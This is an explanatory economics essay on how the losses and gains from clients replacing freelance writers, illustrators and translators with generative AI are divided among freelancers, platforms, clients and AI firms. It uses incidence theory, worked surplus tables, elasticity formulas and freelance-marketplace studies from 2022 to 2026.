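# Who Bears the Costs When Generative AI Replaces Creative Work

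## What it means to ask who bears the cost

Some clients (people or firms that commission creative work or buy licenses to use it) now use generative AI to produce text, images and translations that they used to commission from writers, illustrators and translators. Some people lose income and others gain. Economists call the final division of these losses and gains, after prices and quantities have adjusted, the incidence of the change. Some say that human creators bear the losses. Others say that corporations do, though they make this claim in different ways.

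Suppose a small greeting-card company used to pay an illustrator $100 for a picture through an online marketplace, and now makes the picture with an AI tool. The illustrator loses a fee and the marketplace loses its cut. The card company keeps most of the $100, though it may like the picture less. People who buy the cards may pay a little less for them, or may get duller cards at the same price. The AI company collects a fee for its tool. The owners of the works on which it trained its model, who may include the illustrator, may receive a license payment or nothing.

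She bears the first loss. How much poorer she ends up depends on whether she finds another client, whether she cuts her price to win this one back, and what hundreds of other illustrators in her position do at the same time.

### A tax that somebody else pays

Tax economists have long dealt with this problem, because the person legally required to send a tax to the government can often recover some of it from somebody else. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, distinguish statutory incidence, how the legal payments are divided, from economic incidence, how much worse off each group ends up. The two differ because a tax changes what people buy and sell, which changes prices.

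On average, shoppers bear most of the cost of soda taxes, although cities collect the taxes from distributors. In 2015 Berkeley, California, began to charge distributors of sugary drinks one cent per ounce, or 12 cents on a 12-ounce can, and other US cities followed. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption*, pooled studies of these taxes and estimated that about 80 percent of the tax was passed on to shoppers in higher prices. At that rate, a shopper pays nearly 10 cents more for the can, and the distributor and the shop absorb a little over 2 cents between them.

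How a cost is split between buyers and sellers depends largely on how easily each side can stop buying or selling. Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one percent. An earlier review that Shen and colleagues cite put the elasticity of demand for the taxed drinks at −1.5, so a 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by about 1.5 percent. In the standard model, the less elastic side of a market bears more of a tax, and each side's share can be calculated from the two elasticities with a short formula. The US payroll tax is the textbook example. The law divides it equally between employer and employee, but Metcalf and Fullerton report the standard view that employees bear all of it, because most economists think pay has little effect on people's willingness to work. An illustrator who would keep working at almost any rate of pay is in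 a similarly weak position.

The evidence doesn't always fit the model. *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti 2024) reviews two decades of studies and finds that employers may bear most of their own share of payroll taxes. It also finds that consumers mostly bear increases in value-added tax, the sales tax common in Europe, while firms mostly keep the cuts. An AI tool resembles a tax cut for the client because it lowers costs, so it would be a mistake to assume that clients pass savings on to their customers as readily as they pass on cost increases.

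### Income and surplus

An illustrator who loses a commission loses less than the full fee, because she also gets her time back. Economists therefore look at surplus. A seller's surplus is the amount she receives above the least she would accept, and a buyer's surplus is the difference between what the thing is worth to them and what they pay.

Some invented numbers help. Say the picture is worth $130 to the card company, which pays $100 for it. The marketplace keeps $15 and the illustrator receives $85, though she would have done the job for $60. The card company then switches to an AI tool and pays $5 for a picture that is worth $110 to it. The AI company spends $1 on computing. Leaving aside the marketplace's running costs, the accounts look like this:

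| | Surplus before | Surplus after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | $25 | $0 | −$25 |
| Marketplace | $15 | $0 | −$15 |
| Card company | $30 | $105 | +$75 |
| AI company | $0 | $4 | +$4 |
| Total | $70 | $109 | +$39 |

The illustrator's income falls by $85 and her surplus by $25. The $60 difference is what her hours are worth to her in another use.

A transfer is a loss to one party that is matched by an equal gain to another. The card company and the AI company together gain $79, of which $40 is a transfer from the illustrator and the marketplace. The other $39 is a net gain to society, because using AI frees up $60 worth of the illustrator's time, while the picture is worth $20 less and the computing costs $1.

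The total surplus could also fall. If the AI picture were worth only $60 to the card company, the company would still switch, because paying $5 for it would leave a surplus of $55, more than the $30 it gets from hiring the illustrator. But the total would drop by $11, from $70 to $59, because the company has no reason to count what the illustrator and the marketplace lose.

Payments to the owners of training data fit into the same accounts. If the AI company pays them $1 of its $5, that dollar is a cost to the company but a transfer in the total, which does not change. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) makes this distinction in a model of a platform that shares AI revenue with creators. The total is therefore a poor guide to who bears the cost.

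Estimates of surplus from real markets are scarce. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, by Stanton and Thomas, provides one using about 170,000 hourly job postings on a large freelance marketplace between January 2008 and June 2010. They measured how sharply a higher bid reduced a freelancer's chance of being hired, and used this to estimate the markup each freelancer added to the lowest rate worth accepting. Bids averaged $11.43 an hour. Hired freelancers gained a surplus of about $1.97 an hour and buyers about $2.27. Because the data are old, Stanton and Thomas also surveyed 113 freelancers on the platform in 2023, asking for the lowest hourly rate they would have taken on their last hourly job. The answers implied markups of 23 to 38 percent, close to the 27 percent estimated from the earlier data.

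On those figures, a freelancer who loses an hour of work at the average bid loses a little over $10 of income, after the platform's 10 percent fee, and about $2 of surplus. This is a fair account of one lost job in a healthy market, but it understates the loss of surplus when many clients leave at once, because the lowest rate a freelancer will accept depends on what other work is available. In the survey, 89 percent said they considered other work on the platform when they set their bids, and 41 percent had no income except from platforms. Suppose the illustrator would accept no less than $60 only because another client was offering similar work. If that client also switches to AI, and she values a free afternoon at $20, her loss of surplus on the $85 job is $65. As more clients switch, the loss of surplus gets closer to the loss of income.

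### Companies pass their losses on

Three rows of the table are companies, but a company cannot ultimately bear a cost. According to Auerbach (2006), *Who Bears the Corporate Tax?*, the cardinal rule of incidence analysis is that "only individuals can bear the burden of taxation". A company that loses money can pay its shareholders less, cut its staff or their wages, press its suppliers for lower prices, or charge its customers more. If a stock-image agency loses sales and pays its photographers less, it has shifted part of its loss to them.

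Ignoring the rule leads to strange results. Analysts expected the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 to lower taxes on individuals and raise them on corporations, leaving total revenue about the same. Government tables of taxes paid by each income class usually left out the corporate tax. As Auerbach points out, one could therefore say the act cut taxes for every income class at no cost to the government.

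Official analysts now mostly trace the corporate income tax to people. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) counts it among household taxes, and the US Treasury's *Summary of OTA Distribution Methodology* (2021) assumes that workers and owners of capital bear it. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, assigns 80 percent of it to investment returns and 20 percent to wages and other labor income. Those shares are assumptions about a tax on profits across a whole economy, and a marketplace that loses its illustration business could divide the loss quite differently.

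Shareholders are a mixed group as well. According to figures that Auerbach reproduces, US households directly owned less than half of US corporate equity at the end of 2004, and mutual funds and retirement funds held most of the rest. Richer families still owned much more stock. In 2001, the median holding was $248,000 among stock-owning families in the top tenth by income, compared with $34,000 among all stock-owning families.

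Passing a loss on to others takes time. Auerbach's example is that nobody can easily turn a nuclear power plant into a tractor, so owners of existing equipment may bear a new tax for years. A trained illustrator has the same difficulty because she has spent years learning a skill that she cannot quickly replace with another.

Losses also spread to people in other lines of work. In economist Arnold Harberger's 1962 model, a tax on corporations drives investors into other kinds of business, where the extra money lowers returns until investors earn the same after tax in both, so owners who never paid the tax bear much of it. Displaced illustrators who take up graphic design could similarly push down designers' rates, including those of designers whose clients have never used an AI tool.

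Companies pass on gains in the same ways, but seldom as planned. When France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants by 9 percentage points, the government wanted owners, workers and diners to share the money equally. According to the study Benzarti describes, diners got about 13 percent and firms about 55 percent, with the rest going to workers and suppliers. The card company's $75 could likewise be split among its owners, workers, customers and suppliers.

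### Finding the loss in the data

Researchers who look for these effects usually start by sorting jobs by their exposure to generative AI, which helps them decide which workers to compare. Work is exposed if a generative AI system can largely do its tasks. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) caution in *AI and jobs* that measures of exposure cover whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that affect how likely and how fast it is. A freelancer can therefore do highly exposed work and keep every client.

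The comparison is usually a difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design of its kind. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. The soda studies, for instance, compared cities that had the tax with cities that did not. Suppose that after the release of an image generator, illustration jobs on a marketplace fall from 1,000 a month to 700, while jobs in a less exposed category fall from 1,000 to 900. The estimated effect is a loss of 200 jobs, which is the 300 that illustration lost minus the 100 that it would presumably have lost anyway. This estimate depends on what economists call the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that both categories would have lost the same number of jobs without the image generator. A comparison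 group is a bad one if it was already on a different trend, or if AI affects it too. If AI also destroyed 50 jobs in the comparison category, the true loss in illustration is 250 and the estimate is too small. If clients spent their savings in the comparison category, the estimate is too large. Choosing a closely related group does not solve this, since *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that such a group may share the spillover and may not share the trend. Researchers commonly check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes methods that still work when the trends diverge by a limited amount. But two categories that moved together for years can still diverge, for reasons unrelated to AI, in the month the image generator comes out.

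## How a fall in demand is divided between freelancers, platforms and clients

A difference-in-differences estimate might show that illustrators on a marketplace lost 200 jobs a month. Their loss of income also depends on the price of the jobs that remain. Freelancers competing for less work may cut their rates, which transfers money from those who still have work to the clients who hire them. How far rates fall depends on the elasticities of supply and demand.

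### The formulas

Suppose some clients start to use AI, so that at any given price clients as a group want d percent less human work than before. At the old price freelancers now offer more work than clients want, and the price begins to fall. Call the eventual fall p percent. If eS is the elasticity of supply, freelancers respond by offering eS × p percent less work. If eD is the elasticity of demand, written without its minus sign, clients buy eD × p percent more than they would have at the old price, which makes up for part of the original d percent. The price stops falling when freelancers offer exactly what clients want:

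eS × p = d − eD × p

Rearranging gives the percentage falls in price and in quantity:

- Price falls by d / (eS + eD)
- Quantity falls by d × eS / (eS + eD)

As with a tax, the less elastic side does worse. If freelancers would do the same amount of work at any price (eS = 0), the price falls by d/eD percent and no jobs disappear. If they would all leave at the smallest price cut, the price doesn't change and the number of jobs falls by d percent.

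When the price of human pictures falls, the clients that return are those for which an AI picture is a poor substitute. For example, a client might value a human picture at $130 and an AI picture, which costs $5, at $45. The AI picture gives it a surplus of $40, so it will pay up to $90 for the human one. It leaves when the human picture costs $100 and returns when the price falls to $85. The greeting-card company also values the human picture at $130, but it values the AI picture at $110, so it would now pay at most $25 for the human one. An illustrator who needs $60 can't win it back.

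### A thousand commissions

In this example, a marketplace has 1,000 commissions at $100 each, of which the platform keeps 20 percent and the freelancer gets $80. We assume that d is 30 and eD is 1.5. The table compares freelancers with few other options (eS = 0.5) to those who can easily switch to other work (eS = 2).

| | Before | eS = 0.5 | eS = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $85 | $91.43 |
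| Commissions | 1,000 | 925 | 829 |
| Freelancers' receipts | $80,000 | $62,900 | $60,600 |
| Platform's fees | $20,000 | $15,725 | $15,150 |
| Freelancers' loss of surplus | | $11,550 | $6,270 |
| Platform's loss of fees | | $4,275 | $4,850 |

In the eS = 0.5 column, the freelancer's share of each commission falls by $12, from $80 to $68, for a total loss of $11,100 on the 925 commissions that remain. Freelancers lose less than $12 of surplus on each of the other 75, because the people who give them up have something else to do worth between $68 and $80 to them. At an average of $6 each, that adds $450. The platform loses $3 on each remaining commission and its whole $20 fee on each of the 75 lost.

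Freelancers with few other options lose nearly twice as much surplus as those with more options, although their earnings fall less (21 percent, against 24 percent). They keep more of the work because they accept worse terms. Comparing earnings alone would therefore misidentify which group loses more.

How readily freelancers leave affects the platform's loss much less than their own. The platform loses $4,000 if freelancers never leave and $6,000 if they leave at the first pay cut, while the freelancers' loss falls from $16,000 to zero.

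Clients gain whether or not they use AI. Those that still hire freelancers pay $15 less for each of the 925 remaining commissions, saving $13,875 in all. This saving is a transfer of $11,100 from freelancers and $2,775 from the platform. A client that switches to AI gains the difference in price minus the value of any lost quality. The card company gained $75 this way. Every client that switches gains at least $15, because it could have saved that much by buying the human picture for $85.

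The formulas are approximations that work best for small changes, and a 30 percent fall in demand is large. If both elasticities are constant at every price, the exact price in the eS = 0.5 case is about $84 instead of $85, 915 commissions remain, and freelancers lose about $12,500. The formulas also assume one price for one kind of picture, and one value of eS. Because retraining takes time, eS is probably small in the first months and larger later. In that case, the price would drop to around $85 and then partly recover as freelancers leave.

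### When freelancers use AI themselves

AI also lets freelancers offer more work. An illustrator who finishes a picture in half the time can take on more commissions or accept a lower rate, and people who could not draw well enough before can start to sell. Suppose freelancers as a group offer s percent more work at any given price. By the same steps as before, the price falls by s / (eS + eD) percent and the number of commissions rises by s × eD / (eS + eD) percent. Total earnings change by roughly s × (eD − 1) / (eS + eD) percent, so they rise only if eD, the elasticity of demand, is above one.

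The earlier example started with 1,000 commissions at $100. With eS = 0.5, s = 20 and eD = 1.5, the price falls to $90, the number of commissions rises to 1,150, and clients' total spending rises from $100,000 to $103,500. If eD is 0.5 instead, the price falls to $80, the number of commissions rises to 1,100, and total spending falls to $88,000.

Freelancers would not always be worse off if their total earnings fell, since those who save hours can use them for something else. But if newcomers increase the supply, existing freelancers face the lower price without having saved any time, and they share total earnings with more people. The first illustrators to adopt an AI tool earn more by selling more pictures at the old price. This gives the rest a reason to adopt it too, and the price falls as they do.

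The two shifts can happen together. With d = 30, s = 20, eD = 1.5 and eS = 0.5, the price falls by 25 percent to $75 and the number of commissions rises to 1,075. Freelancers sell more pictures than before AI but receive $64,500 for them instead of $80,000, so someone who counted only jobs would wrongly conclude that AI had helped them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied a large freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023, a period that spans the release of ChatGPT. In categories of work that ChatGPT does well, they found that demand and supply both fell, but supply fell less, so the average job drew more bids. Supply held up best in programming. Liu and colleagues attribute this to freelancers from other fields who used ChatGPT to write code, drawn by average pay of about $345 per job, compared with about $239 for other jobs.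 Freelancers with higher ratings and more revenue per bid were the most likely to move. Because demand for programming was also falling, those who moved may have gained individually while increasing competition for the programmers already there.

### When the price cannot fall

Some prices, such as a stock-image library's subscription rates, do not adjust. If the price in the example stays at $100, clients buy 700 pictures instead of 1,000. Freelancers' receipts fall by $24,000 and the platform's fees by $6,000, and the clients who still buy gain nothing.

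A fixed price also changes which freelancers lose out. When the price can fall, the freelancers with the best alternatives drop out, so they lose little surplus. When it can't, a freelancer who would gladly work for half the money can't undercut the others, and she may be the one who loses the sale. A photographer whose pictures are already in a library is in the worst position, because another sale would have required no more work from her, and she loses surplus equal to her whole share of the payment.

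### How easily freelancers leave

Rates on freelance marketplaces are free to move, but they did not fall in the best-documented collapse in demand for a single skill. In April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support Adobe Flash, a set of tools for making web animations and games, on its mobile devices. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks the effects on a large online labor market, where the number of jobs requiring Flash fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015. Hourly pay for Flash work held steady, and the number of applicants per job stayed roughly constant. Specialists had begun applying for other kinds of work while Flash jobs were still fairly plentiful, and new freelancers avoided the skill. In terms of the formulas, supply was so elastic that nearly all of the adjustment was in the quantity of work rather than in pay.

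The averages don't show that older Flash specialists took lower hourly pay and worked fewer hours, while younger ones got modest raises. Horton and Tambe attribute this to younger workers having longer careers ahead in which to use the skills a job teaches. That gave them more reason to abandon a declining technology, so they asked for extra pay to stay with it.

Supply can also grow quickly. According to *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, a study of TaskRabbit, a marketplace for household chores, sellers did almost twice as many tasks when demand doubled, and prices hardly rose. The collapse of the ruble in 2014 nearly doubled the ruble value of the dollars that Russian freelancers earned online. Horton (2021) estimated in *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace* that each 10 percent rise in the dollar against the ruble led Russians to send 14 percent more applications. Most of the increase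 came from people who had not been active before, while those already working on the site raised their hours by only about 1.6 percent. Russians did not cut their rates to win more work, but they made up 1 to 3 percent of hired freelancers, too few to move the market price.

These studies suggest that eS is low among people already doing the work and well above one once newcomers and leavers are counted. Applying the Flash result directly to illustrators would be risky. Flash specialists moved into other web skills, and Horton and Tambe note that pay holds up in this way only if those other markets are large enough to absorb the arrivals. For illustrators whose nearest alternatives are graphic design and animation, clients may be turning to AI there too. In that case eS is lower and the price falls further.

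Some freelancers also respond to a shortage of work by searching harder. Cantarella and Strozzi (2026), in *Task search and labor supply in the platform economy*, used a 2021 survey covering nine EU countries to separate platform workers' paid hours from the unpaid time they spend looking for tasks. Workers' hours barely responded to the pay rate, but they worked more when longer searches cut their effective hourly earnings. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of their actual and desired hours, so it is less reliable than one from platform records. It is consistent, however, with the rise in bids per job that Liu and colleagues found.

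The formulas omit the time freelancers spend on extra bidding. Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired freelancers on the platform they studied gained $4.52 million of surplus over 30 months. Assuming five minutes per application, they also estimate that all applicants together spent $2.62 million worth of time applying, which leaves a net surplus of $1.9 million. If there had been 30 percent less work and freelancers had sent just as many applications, the gross surplus would have been about $3.2 million and the net surplus only about $0.5 million.

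### How easily clients leave

Demand on the same marketplace was very elastic. Stanton and Thomas estimate that a 1 percent rise in every bid on a job lowered the client's chance of hiring anyone by about 3.6 percent. If eD were 3.6 in the example, with eS at 0.5, the price would fall by about 7 percent instead of 15, because a small cut would bring many clients back. With demand this elastic, freelancers' own use of AI would also raise their total earnings. But the data are old, and the figure includes clients who took the job to another marketplace, so demand for illustration as a whole must be less elastic than demand on one site.

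Stanton and Thomas also simulated a 10 percent tax that clients would pay when they hire. Bids rose by almost 9 percent, so freelancers passed most of the tax on to clients. But the share of posted jobs that ended in a hire fell by about a quarter, clients who had faced higher prices posted fewer jobs later, and freelancers' total surplus dropped by 59 percent. Even if the government gave freelancers all the revenue, they would still be 37 percent worse off. Stable rates are therefore poor evidence that freelancers have avoided losses, because they may have lost work that clients never posted.

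There is little evidence on eD from elsewhere. *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets* (Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues, 2021) covers 428,484 projects that clients posted between November 2014 and October 2016 on PeoplePerHour, a British marketplace where design and web development make up about half the work. It reports almost no link between the budgets clients set and the number of projects they posted. But larger budgets often go with larger projects, so this is weak evidence of what clients would do if every freelancer charged more.

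### Who sets the price

The formulas assume that no single client can set the price. A buyer of labor has monopsony power if it can cut pay without losing all its workers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure this power by η, the elasticity of labor supply to one firm. They report that most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. In the basic model, a firm pays the fraction η/(1 + η) of what the last worker it hires is worth to it, which would be about two-thirds at the median.

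Estimates for online marketplaces are far lower. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks at a rate that workers can accept or decline. They measured how long each of more than 600,000 batches of tasks stayed up, as a sign of how readily workers accepted it. Better-paid batches stayed up longer, presumably because they were harder, so the researchers used machine learning on the task descriptions and other details to compare similar tasks. After that adjustment, a 10 percent higher rate shortened the wait by less than 1 percent. Five experiments that varied pay at random produced similar results, with an average elasticity of 0.14.

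Work on Mechanical Turk is very different from illustration, but Duch-Brown and colleagues found labor supply elasticities between 0.06 and 0.15 on PeoplePerHour, where freelancers do skilled work and can bargain. The site had many clients, and none had a large share of the market, so their power must come from something other than size, perhaps freelancers' strong preferences for particular jobs or the effort of comparing many postings.

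An elasticity of 0.1 would imply pay of only 9 percent of what the work is worth, which is hard to believe. Caldwell and colleagues warn against inferring pay from η, because employers face other constraints, such as the need to pay enough for workers to make an effort. η also differs from eS. Duch-Brown and colleagues cite estimates from a US job site of 0.6 for the whole market and 5.8 for a single firm. The single-firm figure should be larger, since it is easier to leave one employer than to stop working. The low figures on Mechanical Turk and PeoplePerHour measure how people respond to the pay on one posting. They are compatible with Horton's high figures, because the fall of the ruble changed the value of every job on the site and gave newcomers a reason to join.

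If clients' monopsony power stays the same, the percentages in the formulas don't change, because a client that always pays the same fraction of the work's worth lowers its offer in proportion when that worth falls. But AI may increase the power of the clients that remain, because freelancers have fewer alternatives when other clients stop hiring. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, randomly varied Uber drivers' pay and found that access to a single competing platform nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labor supply to Uber. The implied gap between pay and worth fell from 68 percent to about 50 percent.

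Platforms, like clients, can have monopsony power. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, estimates that Uber uses this power to charge a higher commission, which lowers drivers' earnings by 15 percent. A freelance marketplace that raised its fee as demand fell would pass some of its loss on to freelancers.

Freelancers also have some pricing power where they set their own rates. Stanton and Thomas found that clients considered only about 18 applicants per job and saw real differences among them, so raising a bid by 1 percent lowered a freelancer's chance of being chosen by only about 4.8 percent. The standard pricing rule sets the markup over cost at 1/(e − 1), where e is this elasticity. An elasticity of 4.8 gives a markup of 26 percent, close to their estimate of 27. An AI tool gives every client another alternative, which should make clients more sensitive to price. If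 e rose to 7, the markup would fall to about 17 percent, and a freelancer with an hourly cost of $7 would make a surplus of about $1.20 per hour worked, down from about $1.85.

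## Writing: what the freelance marketplaces show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and clients could then get a passable blog post or product description for free. Freelance marketplaces were a good place to measure the effects because clients there buy writing one job at a time and can stop without dismissing anyone. Over the following months, three groups of researchers found declines ranging from 2 percent in jobs to 30 percent in postings, and much of the difference comes from what they counted. The studies cover only ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, when it wrote far worse than the models of 2026.

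### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the public work histories of 79,322 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, for January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others. Without adjustments for each freelancer's ratings and past work, the estimated fall in earnings shrinks to 3.5 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

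They then ran the same comparison on designers, image editors and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent, almost exactly as for writers. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their Brookings summary for a general audience, adds that the declines were still growing when their data ended.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found much larger effects in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, which counts job postings on a large global marketplace. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, they report, postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to postings for work that needs manual skills. Postings for writing alone fell by about 30 percent. Image generators reduced postings for image work by 17 percent.

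Liu and colleagues had the fullest records, covering 1.6 million postings with every bid and payment. They used the skills clients listed to sort the postings into 1,082 submarkets of similar work, then scored each submarket by how closely its skills matched the abilities of language models. They counted 917 submarkets as exposed and used the other 165 for comparison. In the nine months after the release, postings in exposed submarkets fell by 22.1 percent relative to the rest, bids by 16.8 percent and total payments by 31.5 percent. The average posting drew about 14 percent more bids.

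| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Jobs and earnings of each freelancer | Postings | Postings, bids and payments in each submarket |
| Exposed work | Writing, editing, proofreading | Writing and coding | 85 percent of submarkets, including programming |
| Comparison | Less affected occupations | Manual-intensive work | The other 15 percent of submarkets |
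| Months after ChatGPT | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Main estimate | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | Postings −21% | Postings −22.1%, payments −31.5% |

### Why the estimates differ

A posting is a request for bids, and most never lead to paid work. Before ChatGPT, the average exposed submarket in Liu and colleagues' data had about 47 postings a month and only 6 completed jobs. A shop owner might post an ad for product descriptions to see what they would cost, then hire nobody. If she now tries ChatGPT first and doesn't post the ad, no writer loses a fee. This may be why completed jobs in the exposed submarkets fell by only about 10 percent, less than half as much as postings. Demirci and colleagues' estimates also measure postings, so they could overstate the loss of paid work by a similar margin.

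The same gap qualifies the claim that competition rose. Each posting drew more bids, but total bids fell by more than completed jobs did, so a bid was probably at least as likely as before to end in paid work.

Hui and colleagues counted actual jobs, and their 2 percent is too small for a different reason. The typical freelancer in their data started no job in about four months out of five. The researchers converted each monthly figure to a scale (the inverse hyperbolic sine) that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but can also handle zero. A change on that scale is close to a percentage change only when zeros are rare. For example, a month with $200 of earnings converts to about 6.0, and a month with nothing converts to 0. If they had recorded earnings in cents, the $200 month would convert to about 10.6, which is 4.6 higher, and the empty month would stay at 0. Writers became 1.2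 percentage points less likely to start a job in a given month, so switching to cents would add about 1.2 percent of 4.6, or 5.5 percentage points, to the estimated fall in earnings. The same data would then show a fall of about 11 percent instead of 5.2.

They put the 1.2-point drop in the chance of starting a job at about a tenth of its previous level, and found that writers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these imply that writers started roughly 14 percent fewer jobs, or about 11 percent if the drop is measured against the average for the whole sample. That is close to Liu and colleagues' figure for completed jobs. Both sets of records are consistent with a loss of a little over a tenth of paid jobs in the first months, even though they seem to disagree by a factor of ten.

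Liu and colleagues' percentages need a smaller correction in the other direction, because the paper reports changes in logarithms as percentage changes, which overstates large falls. An exact conversion reduces the fall in postings from 22.1 percent to about 20 percent and the fall in payments from 31.5 percent to about 27 percent.

The estimates also depend on which freelancers are sampled. Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account. If the writers who lost most were the most likely to leave, the estimate is too low. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after the release, about 7 percent of all bidders. Among those who had earned something beforehand, freelancers who had bid only on exposed work lost 11.6 percent of their monthly earnings relative to those who had bid only on less exposed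 work. Including freelancers who had earned nothing beforehand reduces the estimated loss to 2.3 percent, because their earnings could not fall.

ChatGPT writes code as well as prose, and both Demirci and colleagues and Liu and colleagues counted programming as exposed. Hui and colleagues counted only writing as exposed to ChatGPT and dropped image work, which presumably left programmers in the comparison group. If programmers were losing jobs too, comparing writers with them understates the writers' loss, and Hui and colleagues accept that their estimate is a lower bound for this reason.

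Manual-intensive work is a better comparison in that respect, but it is less like writing, and demand for it could have changed differently for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu and colleagues' 165 comparison submarkets were also about half the size of the exposed ones. When they matched submarkets by size and activity, the fall in postings was nearly the same, at 21.3 percent. When they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found no effect, so an ordinary year-end slump can't explain the result.

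The three groups' findings differ most on image work. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in postings, bids or payments after either the image generators or ChatGPT came out, while Demirci and colleagues found a 17 percent fall in postings. The image generators of 2022 were crude by later standards, so these findings are of limited use for judging what illustrators have lost since.

### Writing on Upwork in 2026

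Liu and colleagues suggested that the market might dip and then recover as freelancers and clients adapted. Writing on Upwork had not recovered by 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that content writing, which covers blogs, articles and scripts, fell from 1.84 percent of postings in the first half of 2025 to 1.27 percent in the first half of 2026. That is a drop of nearly a third. Professional and business writing, a separate category, slipped from about 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Video and animation rose by 1.38 percentage points to just under 10 percent.

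Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing had already fallen more than twice as fast as postings on the site as a whole. Because the whole site was shrinking too, the shares understate what writers lost over that period. Chin and colleagues give no total for 2026, but if, for example, the site had 100,000 postings in the first half of 2025 and 90,000 a year later, content writing would have gone from 1,840 postings to about 1,140. That is a fall of 38 percent, although its share fell by only 31 percent. Video postings would have grown by only about 4 percent, although video's share grew by 16 percent.

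Three of the report's six authors work at OpenAI and three at Upwork. OpenAI sells the tool that clients may be using instead of a writer, and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI is reorganizing freelance work more than removing it. The report presents its comparisons as descriptive and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. Still, neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate the decline in writing, which makes that finding easier to trust.

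Chin and colleagues also compared the postings with a sample of about 37,000 conversations from ChatGPT consumer accounts. Content writing accounted for 14.5 percent of the conversations, more than ten times its share of Upwork postings. They suggest that people use ChatGPT to draft posts and marketing copy that they would otherwise have commissioned. But many people who ask ChatGPT for a blog post would never have paid for one, so a conversation about one isn't necessarily a lost commission.

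Of the 63 kinds of work matched between ChatGPT and Upwork, 43 fit the simple pattern. The work that people did most in ChatGPT, relative to its original share of Upwork, lost share on Upwork, and the work they did least gained share. Web development was an exception, losing 1.98 points between 2025 and 2026, more than any other kind of work, although it accounts for less than half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations. Clients who build websites with AI may be using specialized coding tools that don't show up in a sample of chats.

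Payment records are a more direct way to check whether clients switched to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks company spending on labor marketplaces and on AI providers, and finds firms replacing labor with AI.

Chin and colleagues' most encouraging finding for freelancers is that postings involving AI carried fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other postings in the same category and month. These postings ask for AI skills, require AI tools or want a freelancer to improve something AI produced. Clients who post them seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying higher rates. On hourly contracts, clients offered only about 1.5 percent more per hour for AI-related work, but the freelancers they hired worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Together, those differences come to about 43 percent more pay per contract, and nearly all of the increase is for extra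 hours.

Little of this goes to writers. Between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated written content fell as a share of AI-related postings, while the shares for video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation rose. A copywriter who learns to run marketing campaigns with AI tools might benefit, but she would be doing a different job.

### Fewer jobs or lower pay

The formulas in the last section split a fall in demand between price and quantity. Dividing the formula for quantity by the formula for price gives eS, the elasticity of supply. If writers complete 12 percent fewer jobs and pay per job falls by 6 percent, eS is 2. If pay falls by 24 percent instead, eS is 0.5, and most of the adjustment comes as lower pay for the writers who remain.

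There is little sign that pay per job fell sharply. Among writers who had work in a given month, Hui and colleagues found that jobs fell by 4.7 percent and earnings by 5.1 percent, so pay per job hardly changed. The margin of error for pay per job runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 6 percent.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the average budget that clients posted for exposed work rose by about 6 percent relative to other work, though the result is only weakly significant. Taken literally, it would mean that demand fell and the price rose, which the formulas rule out. A change in the mix of jobs is the likelier explanation, because postings fell by 29.5 percent in low-budget submarkets and by 18.5 percent in high-budget ones. If there were ten jobs at $50 and ten at $200, the average budget would be $125. If ChatGPT then removed half of the $50 jobs and freelancers cut their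 rates by 10 percent on everything else, the average budget of the fifteen remaining jobs would be $135, which is 8 percent higher, although every freelancer would be charging less.

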